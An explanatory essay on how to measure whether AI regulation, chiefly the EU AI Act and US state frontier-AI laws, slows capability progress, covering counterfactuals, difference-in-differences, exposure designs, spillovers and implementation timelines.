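# Measuring whether regulation slows AI capability progress

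## What it means to say that regulation slowed AI progress

AI regulation consists of laws and binding government orders that set conditions on how companies build, test, release or sell AI systems. The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and California and New York have passed narrower laws for developers of the most capable models. Critics often argue that such laws slow AI progress. This is a causal claim, separate from whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and the obvious ways of testing it don't work.

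The frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time, kept advancing after the AI Act entered into force. The best model at that point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model, was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. Progress also sped up. Epoch's trend line rises 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, a few weeks after the Act entered into force.

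Whether the Act slowed AI progress depends on how 2026 as it happened compares with a 2026 in which the EU had passed no such law. Comparing the world before and after the law doesn't answer that question. Hardly anyone would conclude from such a comparison that the Act made progress faster, because the arrival of reasoning models is a far better explanation. For the same reason, the fact that progress continued doesn't show that the Act had no slowing effect.

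### The outcome nobody observes

A little notation helps. Let *Y* be some outcome, say the best ECI score in the world in June 2026. Write *Y*(1) for its value with the law and *Y*(0) for its value without the law. Then

effect of the law = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

We know that *Y*(1) is 162.5. We can never observe the counterfactual, *Y*(0), directly, because the world without the law didn't happen. If *Y*(0) is 164, the law lowered the frontier by 1.5 points. If it is 162.5, the law had no effect, and if it is 161, the law raised the frontier by 1.5 points. The observed score is the same in all three cases. Every study of the subject must therefore estimate *Y*(0), perhaps from countries without the law or by extending the earlier trend, and its accuracy depends on that estimate.

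Governments turn to regulation when AI capabilities jump, so the timing of laws isn't random. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, gives a recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, which until then had firmly opposed AI regulation, briefly explored a government review of such models before deployment, though the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Because of this pattern, strict rules and fast progress will tend to appear together even if the rules slow progress, and a plain correlation between the two could easily have the wrong sign.

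### Four outcomes that go by the name of slowing

Public debate about whether regulation slows AI progress conflates at least four outcomes: a slower world frontier, a country's labs falling behind, later access for a country's users than for users elsewhere, and less AI business in a country. Each can happen without the others, so a study has to pick one quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, and define it exactly. In March 2025, Google complained to the US government that misguided regulation can harm "innovation, national competitiveness, and scientific leadership". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that argues against deregulation, quotes this complaint as typical of the industry's case. Euronews (2026) reported that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late launches in Europe, which is a claim about when consumers get a product.

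Later access is the easiest to document. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of release dates by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, then the top-ranked model on the ECI. This delay didn't slow the frontier, because the model already existed and Americans were using it. European software developers also got access at the same time as American ones through the API, the interface for building applications. A foreign government's rules can also restrict access. On June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, a US export control directive blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Claude Fable 5 had set the ECI record three days earlier and still held it after the directive.

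For labs falling behind, consider Mistral, the leading French developer. In July 2024 its Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5 on the ECI, only 2.5 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2026 its Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scored 161.7. The frontier had passed Mistral's new level some 16 months earlier. Yet in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found no publicly released model that Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had delayed or withheld in the EU. A European lab had dropped far back while European users had the same public models as everyone else. (Whether regulation had anything to do with Mistral's position is another matter, to which the numbers below return.)

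Regulation can reduce AI companies' business without making the best models weaker. The best evidence comes from an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) cites research across 61 countries in which firms with heavy exposure to EU markets lost an average of 8% of profits and 2% of sales after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, twenty models have held the lead since GPT-4, all of them from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A law that repeated the GDPR pattern could therefore reduce the number of AI start-ups on a continent without affecting frontier capabilities.

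It is harder to find a historical example in which only the world frontier slowed, so this one is invented. Suppose every country with a leading lab adopts the same limit on new training, and the limit delays each lab by three months. The frontier advances later than it would have, but no country's labs fall behind another's, users everywhere get the next model on the same day, and companies go on selling the models they already have. The idea of common limits has come up in the industry. When OpenAI published internal measurements of its progress in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field would agree to them.

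### Measures of progress

Once a study has chosen its estimand, the simplest thing to measure is the release date, which is public and exact to the day. Release dates are the right measure of access, but they are an incomplete measure of the frontier because labs hold models that they haven't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that the rate hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but says the internal models ruled that out. Release dates alone therefore couldn't distinguish a law that only delayed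 releases from one that slowed research.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the think tank CFG, citing Epoch, it has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Lawmakers like it because they can write it into a statute as a threshold. But compute is an input, and capability can rise without more of it. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% over the year, and that gains like this came largely without bigger training runs. A cap on compute could therefore have greatly reduced compute while slowing capability progress only modestly.

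The ECI aims to measure capability itself. It combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests than on easy ones. This lets the index cover years in which individual tests became too easy to be useful. It can't capture skills that the benchmarks leave out, and its units have no meaning outside the scale.

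METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4 managed about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026, but the confidence interval on the second figure ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). One Useful Thing counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and the spring of 2026, or about one every four and a half months. At that pace, the distance from 5 to 66 hours is about 17 months of progress, too wide a range to detect a delay of two or three months. METR has since said that its current methods can no longer measure the best models accurately. The tasks are also well defined, with checkable answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons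 on real research work are far shorter and have been growing far more slowly than the METR trend would predict.

OpenAI's measurements of November 2026 add another candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that it misses at least half the picture because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are close together on OpenAI's graph but 27 points apart on the ECI. Someone who used perplexity to judge the regulations of those years would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

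### Turning points into months

"The law cost 1.4 ECI points" tells most readers nothing, so it makes sense to convert the gap into time. Divide it by the speed of the frontier:

delay in months = 12 × (gap in points ÷ points gained per year)

A 1.4-point gap equals about 1.2 months of progress at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, but 2.8 months at the older rate of 6 points a year.

The formula describes a one-off setback, after which progress resumes at its old speed. A law might instead lower the speed. If it cut the rate from 14 points a year to 12.6, the frontier would be 1.4 points short, or 1.2 months late, after one year, and 7 points short, or six months late, after five years. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from first-year data alone, although their long-run effects are very different.

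Normal variation in scores can also hide a small delay. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model in June 2026 runs from about 3 points below the trend line to about 5 points above. That is equivalent to a model arriving anywhere from two and a half months late to more than four months early, even if regulation has no effect. A gap of 1.4 points is too small to distinguish from this variation. When Epoch changed its statistical method in the autumn of 2026, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about 1 point on average. Bogaart and colleagues fairly describe this as no notable change for any frontier model, but it is most of the effect that a one-month delay would have. The frontier also advances in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, which is more than four months of progress at the trend rate.

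### Difference-in-differences

The standard tool for estimating a counterfactual in policy research is difference-in-differences. It needs a group that the law covers, a group that it doesn't, and measurements of both before and after. The estimate is the change in the regulated group minus the change in the unregulated group:

estimate = (*R*after − *R*before) − (*U*after − *U*before)

In this invented example, country A passes an AI law and country B doesn't. The figures are the ECI scores of the best model from each country's labs.

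| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (law) | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Country B (no law) | 104 | 118 | +14 |

The estimated effect of the law is 12 − 14 = −2 points, or about 1.7 months of progress at 14 points a year. Someone who looked only at country A would have seen a gain of 12 points and no sign of a slowdown. Comparing the two countries only afterwards would have meant blaming the law for the full 6-point gap, even though 4 points of it already existed.

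All of this depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. In the example, A's labs would have gained 14 points as well. Nobody can verify this, because it is a claim about *Y*(0), but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the law. For example, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined what happened to petitions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada when a website gave users there an AI writing tool. It used Australia as the comparison because petitions there had followed adequately similar trends beforehand, and it left out the period in which the website was still experimenting with the tool.

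With more than two groups and several laws, researchers usually fit a regression with fixed effects, which amounts to the same subtraction done many times over:

*Y*(*s*,*t*) = *a*(*s*) + *g*(*t*) + *d* × *Law*(*s*,*t*) + error

The term *a*(*s*) accounts for permanent differences between states, *g*(*t*) accounts for whatever happened everywhere in year *t*, and *d* is the estimated effect of the law. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses this design for US state rules on AI-generated campaign material. It counts a candidate as regulated if election day came after the state's law took effect, and uses the day rather than the year because some laws passed partway through a year. The choice of treatment date, the date from which a law could have had an effect, can decide the result for a law that starts in stages, though it seems a minor detail here.

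The same formula can be applied to frontier AI, using Mistral's best scores from July 2024 and April 2026 for the regulated side and those of the American record-holders in the same months for the unregulated side. The result is 15.0 − 31.7 = −16.7 points, or more than 14 months of delay, but it isn't a credible estimate of the AI Act's effect. Mistral was a young company that had been catching up fast, from some 14 points behind the frontier in September 2023 to 2.5 points behind ten months later, so the trends weren't parallel even before the law. The American labs then moved first on reasoning models. They also sell in Europe, so the Act covers them too, and they aren't an unregulated comparison group. The estimate also rests on a single lab, whereas the petition study used 279,131 petitions.

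Even with better data, difference-in-differences can't detect a slowdown that affects every lab equally, because it subtracts whatever happens to both groups. If a law slowed every lab in the world by 3 points, both groups' changes would shrink by 3 points and the estimate would be zero. The method can still detect one country's labs falling behind another's.

### How a law could reach capability

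Most people who say regulation slows AI progress have compliance costs in mind. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including laws, bills and voluntary schemes, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks and reduce them. Staff who do this work aren't improving the next model. But the effect of regulation includes only the cost beyond what the company would have spent anyway. CSIS also found that the US state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice, while the heaviest proposals failed. If a lab would have written its safety framework without the law, most of that expense is also present in *Y*(0) and isn't part of the law's effect.

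There is good evidence from outside AI that regulatory costs can depress innovation. In France, labour regulations become much more burdensome for companies at 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found fewer innovating firms just below that threshold, and firms there also responded less to new demand. Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that the regulations reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. The same mechanism may well affect AI start-ups near a legal threshold, but the 5.4% estimate shouldn't carry over to AI, least of all to companies that passed 50 employees long ago.

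Delayed approval should reduce users' access more than it slows progress at the frontier, because a lab waiting for permission to release one model can usually go on training the next. The exception is a lab that needs the lost revenue to pay for its research. Abiri reports that China's mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. A first delay may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

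Limits on data or compute affect what goes into the model itself. GovAI identifies data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data, as the main regulatory reason for late or missing European releases. Export controls on chips restrict compute. The compute thresholds in US state laws only determine which developers have duties. They do not cap compute, although a developer might choose to stay below a threshold.

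Uncertainty about future rules can delay investment before any rule applies, because waiting is rational when an investment can't be undone and the rules may change. Vinals Musquera and Brennen consider this one of the most consistent findings in the literature, with stronger evidence than there is against regulation itself. They cite a study of medical devices in which the first product in a new category spent about a third longer in US approval than the products that followed, and the delays fell when regulators issued objective guidance. Companies may also move, or threaten to. Abiri mentions a survey in which 43% of British founders were considering a headquarters abroad. Britain would lose business if they moved, but frontier progress might not slow, since the same people may build the same models elsewhere.

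The medical device study also points to the opposite effect, in which clear rules raise investment. Abiri argues for this effect at length. His best example is the regulatory sandbox of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which lets firms test new financial products under supervision. Participants' funding rose by 15%, and they were 50% more likely to raise capital. He also cites the Porter hypothesis, which claims that well-designed environmental standards trigger enough innovation to more than repay the cost of compliance, and a meta-analysis of 58 studies that supports it. Some of his evidence is weaker than he acknowledges. Firms that completed sandbox testing attracted 6.6 times the investment of their peers, but investors might have favoured the firms able to complete it anyway. The environmental analogy is also incomplete. Emission rules produced innovation in cleaner cars, which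 was their aim. By the same logic, AI safety rules should produce better safety methods, but it is an open question whether those methods would speed up capability progress or compete with it for staff and compute.

So neither theory nor studies of other industries settle the sign of the effect. The studies also disagree about which kind of innovation suffers. Aghion and colleagues find that French labour law reduced incremental innovation but not radical breakthroughs, while the GDPR research that Vinals Musquera and Brennen review includes firms that shifted from radical new products towards incremental improvement. This disagreement matters for frontier AI because the ECI trend steepened with one radical change, the move to reasoning models. Regulation that works like French labour law would mostly reduce small refinements, but regulation that works like the GDPR could prevent the next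 change of that size. Vinals Musquera and Brennen conclude that the literature doesn't support the claim that regulation consistently suppresses innovation or that it consistently promotes it. A study of AI laws should therefore allow for either sign, and for different signs on different estimands, since a law could bring investment into a country and still make its users wait for the newest model.

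## Labs that operate worldwide leave few clean comparison groups

Difference-in-differences assumes not only parallel trends but also that the law has no effect on the unregulated place. Statisticians call this second assumption no interference, and they call an effect on the unregulated place a spillover. The assumption was reasonable in the petition study, because an AI writing tool for American, British and Canadian users was unlikely to change what Australians wrote. It is much less reasonable for frontier AI. A lab trains a frontier model once and then sells it in many countries, so if a law in one country changes the model itself, users everywhere get the changed model. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude comes from outside the United States.

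The AI Act also explicitly covers foreign labs. Its scope clause, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, includes any company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many different uses, like Claude or GPT) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 106*, applies the duty to have a copyright policy regardless of where the model was trained. If a lab releases a model only outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for European customers, the model still counts as being on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, and the lab has the duties of a provider unless it explicitly excluded EU use.

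The labs with the heaviest duties under the EU AI Act are mostly American. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a critical commentary for the Washington think tank ITIF, cites an Epoch AI count of 12 developers that have probably trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act's stricter duties start. Seven are American and one is European. A study that used the United States as its unregulated comparison would therefore put most of the strictly regulated labs in the wrong group. US states also have AI laws, though CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law. Even without spillovers, the study would be comparing heavier regulation with lighter regulation.

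### Which way the error runs

Write *r* for the law's true effect on the regulated place and *u* for its effect on the comparison place. If the two places would otherwise have changed equally, then

estimate = *r* − *u*

effect on the world total = *r* + *u*

The two are equal only when *u* is zero. In this invented example, two countries each start with 100 AI projects, one passes a law, and nothing else changes.

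| What companies do | Regulated country | Comparison country | Estimate | Change in world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon 20 projects in the regulated country | 80 | 100 | −20 | −20 |
| Move 10 projects abroad | 90 | 110 | −20 | 0 |
| Abandon 20 projects in each country | 80 | 80 | 0 | −40 |

The bottom row shows the extreme case of labs applying one country's rules everywhere. Suppose a lab spends two extra months testing its one global model to satisfy the EU, then launches it everywhere on the same day. Americans also wait two months longer, so comparing EU and US release dates gives an estimated effect of zero. If the law lowers European labs' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 2 points and American labs' scores by 1.5, comparing the two groups gives an estimate of −0.5, a quarter of the true European loss.

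The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Nagrath argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of the models and high-risk systems that Europeans use. If she is right, *u* could be larger than *r*. With a loss of 0.5 points for European labs and 1.5 for American ones, the estimate is +1. The Act then appears to have helped Europe's labs because they gained on their American rivals, even though it made both groups' models worse.

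Relocation produces the opposite error. When 10 projects move, the regulated country loses 10 and the comparison country gains 10, so the subtraction counts every move twice. The estimate is −20, double the regulated country's loss, even though the world has lost no projects. A researcher can't tell from the estimate alone whether companies moved 10 projects or abandoned 20. Adding comparison countries helps somewhat. If ten countries take in one project each, their average rises by 1 and the estimate is −11, close to the regulated country's loss of 10. But the effect on the world is still zero, and the moves would probably not spread so evenly because frontier AI work is so concentrated in the United States.

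Knowledge also crosses borders through publications and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Abiri argues that this makes technological leads short-lived, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. When labs catch up this quickly, regulation can greatly reduce the research capacity of a country's labs without making them fall far behind.

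Suppose that without the law, a country's best model would have risen from 98 to 112 points over a year, while the best foreign model rose from 100 to 114. With the law, the country's labs would reach only 104 through their own research. Then a foreign lab releases an open-weight model that scores 110, and the country's labs match that score by building on it. Subtracting the foreign gain from the country's gain gives an estimated effect of 12 − 14 = −2 points. That is the correct effect on the score of the country's best model, but it understates the effect on what the country's labs can achieve on their own, which is −8 points. The hidden lag could appear years later if foreign labs stopped releasing their weights, and by then few people would connect it with the law.

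### Threats to leave and recorded moves

Whether relocation is a serious problem for studies of AI regulation depends on how common it is, and most of the evidence is about what people said they might do. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the Act, in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if regulation became too onerous. It didn't leave, and GovAI found that in early 2026 it was still releasing its public models there without delay. The survey of British founders who were considering a headquarters abroad also measured intentions. Nagrath warns that the Act could deter American investment in AI, but her evidence concerns market shares and the size of possible fines, and she doesn't identify an investment that a company cancelled or moved.

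Evidence from one leading lab, Anthropic, points towards expansion in Europe. In September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Anthropic planned to fill more than 100 positions in Dublin, London and Zurich. In November it announced plans for offices in Paris and Munich. According to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*, it had already tripled its European staff over the preceding year, and it said the European workforce would include research and engineering as well as sales.

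This is decent evidence against an exodus but weak evidence about the law's effect. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, and a company with that much new demand will hire almost regardless of regulation. It might have hired even more people without the Act. A total for Europe also can't show whether the Act shifted research from Dublin or Paris to London or Zurich, which are outside the EU. Answering that would require yearly staff numbers for each site, split by type of work, which researchers can partly reconstruct from data on inventors and job changes.

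There seems to be no well-documented case of a leading lab moving its headquarters, researchers or training because of an AI law. A simple explanation for the AI Act is that its obligations depend on where a lab sells its model. Moving a research team from Paris to London would not change the lab's obligations for a model it sells in Germany. To escape them, the lab would have to give up its German customers. Relocation is a more plausible response to rules that depend on where the work takes place, such as French labour law or limits on where companies may build data centres. For the AI Act, the bigger risk is probably that labs comply everywhere, which would shrink the estimated effect towards zero. A small difference between Europe and the United States would therefore be poor evidence that the Act does little to slow progress.

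### Comparing companies by their exposure

One solution is to sort companies by how much business they do in the regulated market rather than by where they are based. A Californian company with many European customers then counts as heavily regulated, while a German company that sells mainly to Asia counts as lightly regulated. Economists call this an exposure design. The best-known example for technology regulation is the 61-country GDPR study that Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper, first reported the study's findings of an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales.

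Chen and colleagues started with trade tables for 2010, eight years before the GDPR took effect. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output that it sold to the EU. Then they fitted a regression to company accounts from 2011 to 2020, which in simplified form is

*Y*(*f*,*t*) = *a*(*f*) + *g*(*c*,*j*,*t*) + *b* × *Share*(*c*,*i*) × *After*(*t*) + error

Here *Y* is the logarithm of company *f*'s profits or sales in year *t*. The terms *a* and *g* are again fixed effects, now for each company and for each year in the company's country *c* and broad sector *j*. *Share* is the 2010 export share of the company's narrower industry *i*, and *After* is 0 before 2018 and 1 from then on. The coefficient *b* measures whether profits fell more in industries that sold more to Europe. To get an average effect, Chen and colleagues multiplied *b* by the average share, 6.5%.

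That last step allows a rough check on the 8%. An average effect of −8% at an average share of 6.5% means that *b* is about −1.2. For an industry that sold half its output to the EU, the same equation predicts that profits fell by nearly half. Losses that large across much of European industry would be hard to miss, which suggests that *b* reflects something besides data protection.

The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), gives much smaller numbers. It covers 276,638 patenting companies in 31 countries, excluding EU companies. Its exposure measure counts only sales to European consumers, because the GDPR protects personal data and has little direct bearing on trade between businesses. It also adds a control for general demand from the EU. Across all industries, the paper found no significant effect on profits or sales. In information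 and communication technology, profits fell by 2.1% for each standard deviation of extra exposure, and sales didn't change. The same regression showed no significant effect in manufacturing or mining, where the GDPR should matter less. These are the figures to use, although Vinals Musquera and Brennen were still citing the older ones in April 2026.

Frey and Presidente don't necessarily interpret the 2.1% link as causal, because exposure to Europe may be correlated with other things they couldn't measure. The effect was no longer significant from 2019, which they take as a sign that the costs were mostly temporary. They may well be right, since they also found that the GDPR raised one-off expenses and not ordinary operating costs. But only about 5% of their observations come from 2019, half as many as in a normal year, and 0.3% come from 2020, so some of the fading may reflect a lack of data.

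Frey and Presidente also found the kind of spillover that exposure designs are meant to handle. Companies in industries that bought more digital products and services from EU suppliers saw their profits fall too, by about 2.2% on the same scale, apparently because the suppliers passed on their costs. The GDPR could therefore raise software costs even for a company with no European customers. If the researchers had measured only sales to Europe, they would have treated that company as unaffected. They avoided this by also measuring exposure through purchases, but a researcher has to think of such a channel before testing for it.

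The design also suits frontier labs poorly because it assumes that a company with twice the European share faces roughly twice as much regulation. Much of the work the AI Act requires is tied to the model, so a lab needs a copyright policy and technical documentation whether Europe brings in 5% of its revenue or 50%. Maximum fines are also based on worldwide turnover, reaching 7% for the most serious violations. A lab with a small European business may therefore have almost as much reason to comply as a lab with a large one.

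The shares are also unstable. Chen and colleagues could use 2010 trade shares for a 2018 law because trade patterns change slowly. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and grew ninefold in the region in one year, so the result could depend heavily on the baseline year. The labs with the least exposure are mostly Chinese. Nagrath reports that Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, against more than 95% for American ones. But US export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips. If those controls slowed them, using them as a comparison group for American labs would understate any slowdown caused by the AI Act.

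An exposure design could work much better for the smaller companies that build products on top of AI models, because there are many of them and the share of their business in Europe varies. The results would be evidence about the amount of AI business, and only indirectly about frontier capabilities.

### Size limits and exempt products

Another way to find a comparison group is to study laws that apply only to companies above a certain size. Companies just above the threshold should resemble those just below it, except that the law doesn't cover the smaller ones. Aghion and colleagues could study the French threshold of 50 employees because many French companies are about that size. Several US state bills also limit their duties by size, and CSIS notes that they often define the companies they cover by training compute, and by compute cost or revenue. The revenue threshold for the main duties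 in California's law is $500 million a year.

Very few frontier developers are near that line. Suppose a researcher found three just above it and three just below. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if all three regulated labs made less progress than all three unregulated ones, a result that extreme would turn up by chance one time in 20. Chance could too easily explain any weaker pattern, and a delay of a month or two would be unlikely to separate the two groups completely.

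Frontier labs also don't stay near California's $500 million revenue limit for long. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which means it went from about $380 million in 2024 to about nine times the limit a year later. At that pace, annualised revenue goes from $400 million to $600 million in about two months, which is too short a time to observe a difference in research output. A company growing so fast would also be unlikely to hold back sales to avoid a reporting duty. Even if a comparison at the limit were possible, it would cover only companies with about $500 million in revenue, and its results would be of little use for judging the effect on OpenAI or Google, which are far above the limit.

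Researchers could instead compare the regulated and unregulated products of a single company. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as well as models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A company might sell a civilian assistant that the Act covers and an exempt military version. Both would share the same management, funding and chips, which would remove many of the differences that spoil comparisons between companies or countries.

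Spillovers are likely to be even larger within a company than between countries. A lab's civilian and military products may run on the same underlying model. If the lab postpones that model to prepare for the Act, both products arrive late and comparing them won't reveal the delay. If it moves ten engineers from the civilian product to the military one, the comparison counts the move twice, just as with the projects that crossed a border. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A growing gap between a lab's internal and released models could reveal that it was holding back releases, but the internal models aren't an unregulated control group, because the same researchers and chips produce both. Comparisons within a company are more useful for measuring access, for example when a lab launches one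 chatbot on different dates in different countries.

### World totals

Adding up the whole world avoids the problem of relocation. In the example with the moving projects, the total stays at 200, which correctly shows that the world lost none. A total also includes the losses when labs apply one country's rules everywhere. Together with difference-in-differences it can even separate the two effects. Let *D* be the difference-in-differences estimate and *W* the law's effect on the world total. Since *D* = *r* − *u* and *W* = *r* + *u*,

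*r* = (*W* + *D*) / 2

*u* = (*W* − *D*) / 2

With *D* = −20 and *W* = 0, the regulated country lost 10 projects and the other country gained 10. With *D* = −20 and *W* = −20, the regulated country lost 20 and the other country was unaffected. Because *W* covers the whole world, there is no control group for it, and it has to come from a forecast of what the total would have been without the regulation. If the forecast is off by 10 projects, both *r* and *u* are off by 5, which is half the effect on each country in the first case.

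Effects on the capability frontier can't be added up across countries, because the frontier is the best model in the world. In a comparison of European with American labs, the companies that have held the lead, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are all in the comparison group. The AI Act's effect on the frontier is therefore close to *u*, which difference-in-differences assumes to be zero. Even a perfectly executed study of this kind could measure how far European labs had fallen behind without providing any information about whether the Act had slowed the frontier. To find that out, researchers have to compare the leading labs with their own past, so they need to know when the law could have started to affect those labs.

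## The lag between a law and its effect

A before-and-after comparison needs a cutoff date, and a researcher could defend at least half a dozen for the AI Act. Companies had no duties under the Act on the day it entered into force. The table below combines the main EU dates, from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with those of three American state laws for frontier developers.

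| Date | Place | What happened or starts |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | EU | Proposal |
| December 9, 2023 | EU | Provisional agreement on the text |
| August 1, 2024 | EU | Entry into force |
| February 2, 2025 | EU | First bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models |
| January 1, 2026 | California | Most duties for frontier developers |
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Enforcement of the general-purpose duties, including fines |
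| January 1, 2027 | New York | Duties for frontier developers |
| January 1, 2027 | Illinois | Disclosure and whistleblower duties |
| August 2, 2027 | EU | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | EU | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois | Safety frameworks and audits |
| August 2, 2028 | EU | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

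The April 2021 proposal, though the earliest treatment date, is a poor one for frontier labs because its text gave them little to prepare for. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a legislative history, the Council added provisions for general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the Parliament added its own layered rules for them in June 2023.

A law's deadlines can also move. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. On November 19, 2025, the Commission asked for a postponement in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the official journal on July 24, 2026, nine days before the old deadline. A researcher who took the deadline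 from the 2024 text would be looking for an effect from duties that didn't start that day. Yet companies had two years to prepare for that date, and some presumably spent money on it.

The American start dates make measurement just as difficult. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, gives January 1, 2027 as the start date in both New York and Illinois, so no study can separate the two laws by timing alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in those two states and California as substantially harmonised, so a lab that already complies in California may have little left to do in January 2027. Even if nothing changes then, California's law may have had an effect a year earlier.

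### Acting early and acting late

When companies expect a law, they change their behaviour before it applies. Economists call this anticipation, and it can bias a before-and-after comparison in either direction.

If companies cancel projects a year before a law's duties start, the "before" period already includes part of the law's effect, and a before-and-after comparison understates it. Companies might instead hurry to finish before the deadline. The AI Act gives them a reason to, because under *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A lab with a nearly finished model could gain two years to comply by releasing it in July 2025 instead of September.

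If labs normally release 10 models a quarter but move two releases from the quarter after the deadline to the quarter before it, the count falls from 12 to 8. This looks like a loss of four models, although the labs cancelled none, because comparing the two quarters counts each shifted release twice, as it does with projects that move abroad. Leaving out both quarters would solve the problem here, much as the petition study left out the website's trial period, but this works less well when companies have been adjusting for years.

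The incentive is stronger for high-risk systems. If a company sells one unit of a system before the duties start, the amending regulation lets it keep selling the same type and model without extra requirements. A significant design change brings in the full set of duties, and systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This should lead to a rush of launches before December 2027 and fewer redesigns afterwards. The rush would mostly be a change in timing, but a company that stops improving a product to keep its exemption has slowed down, which a study that counts only new launches would miss.

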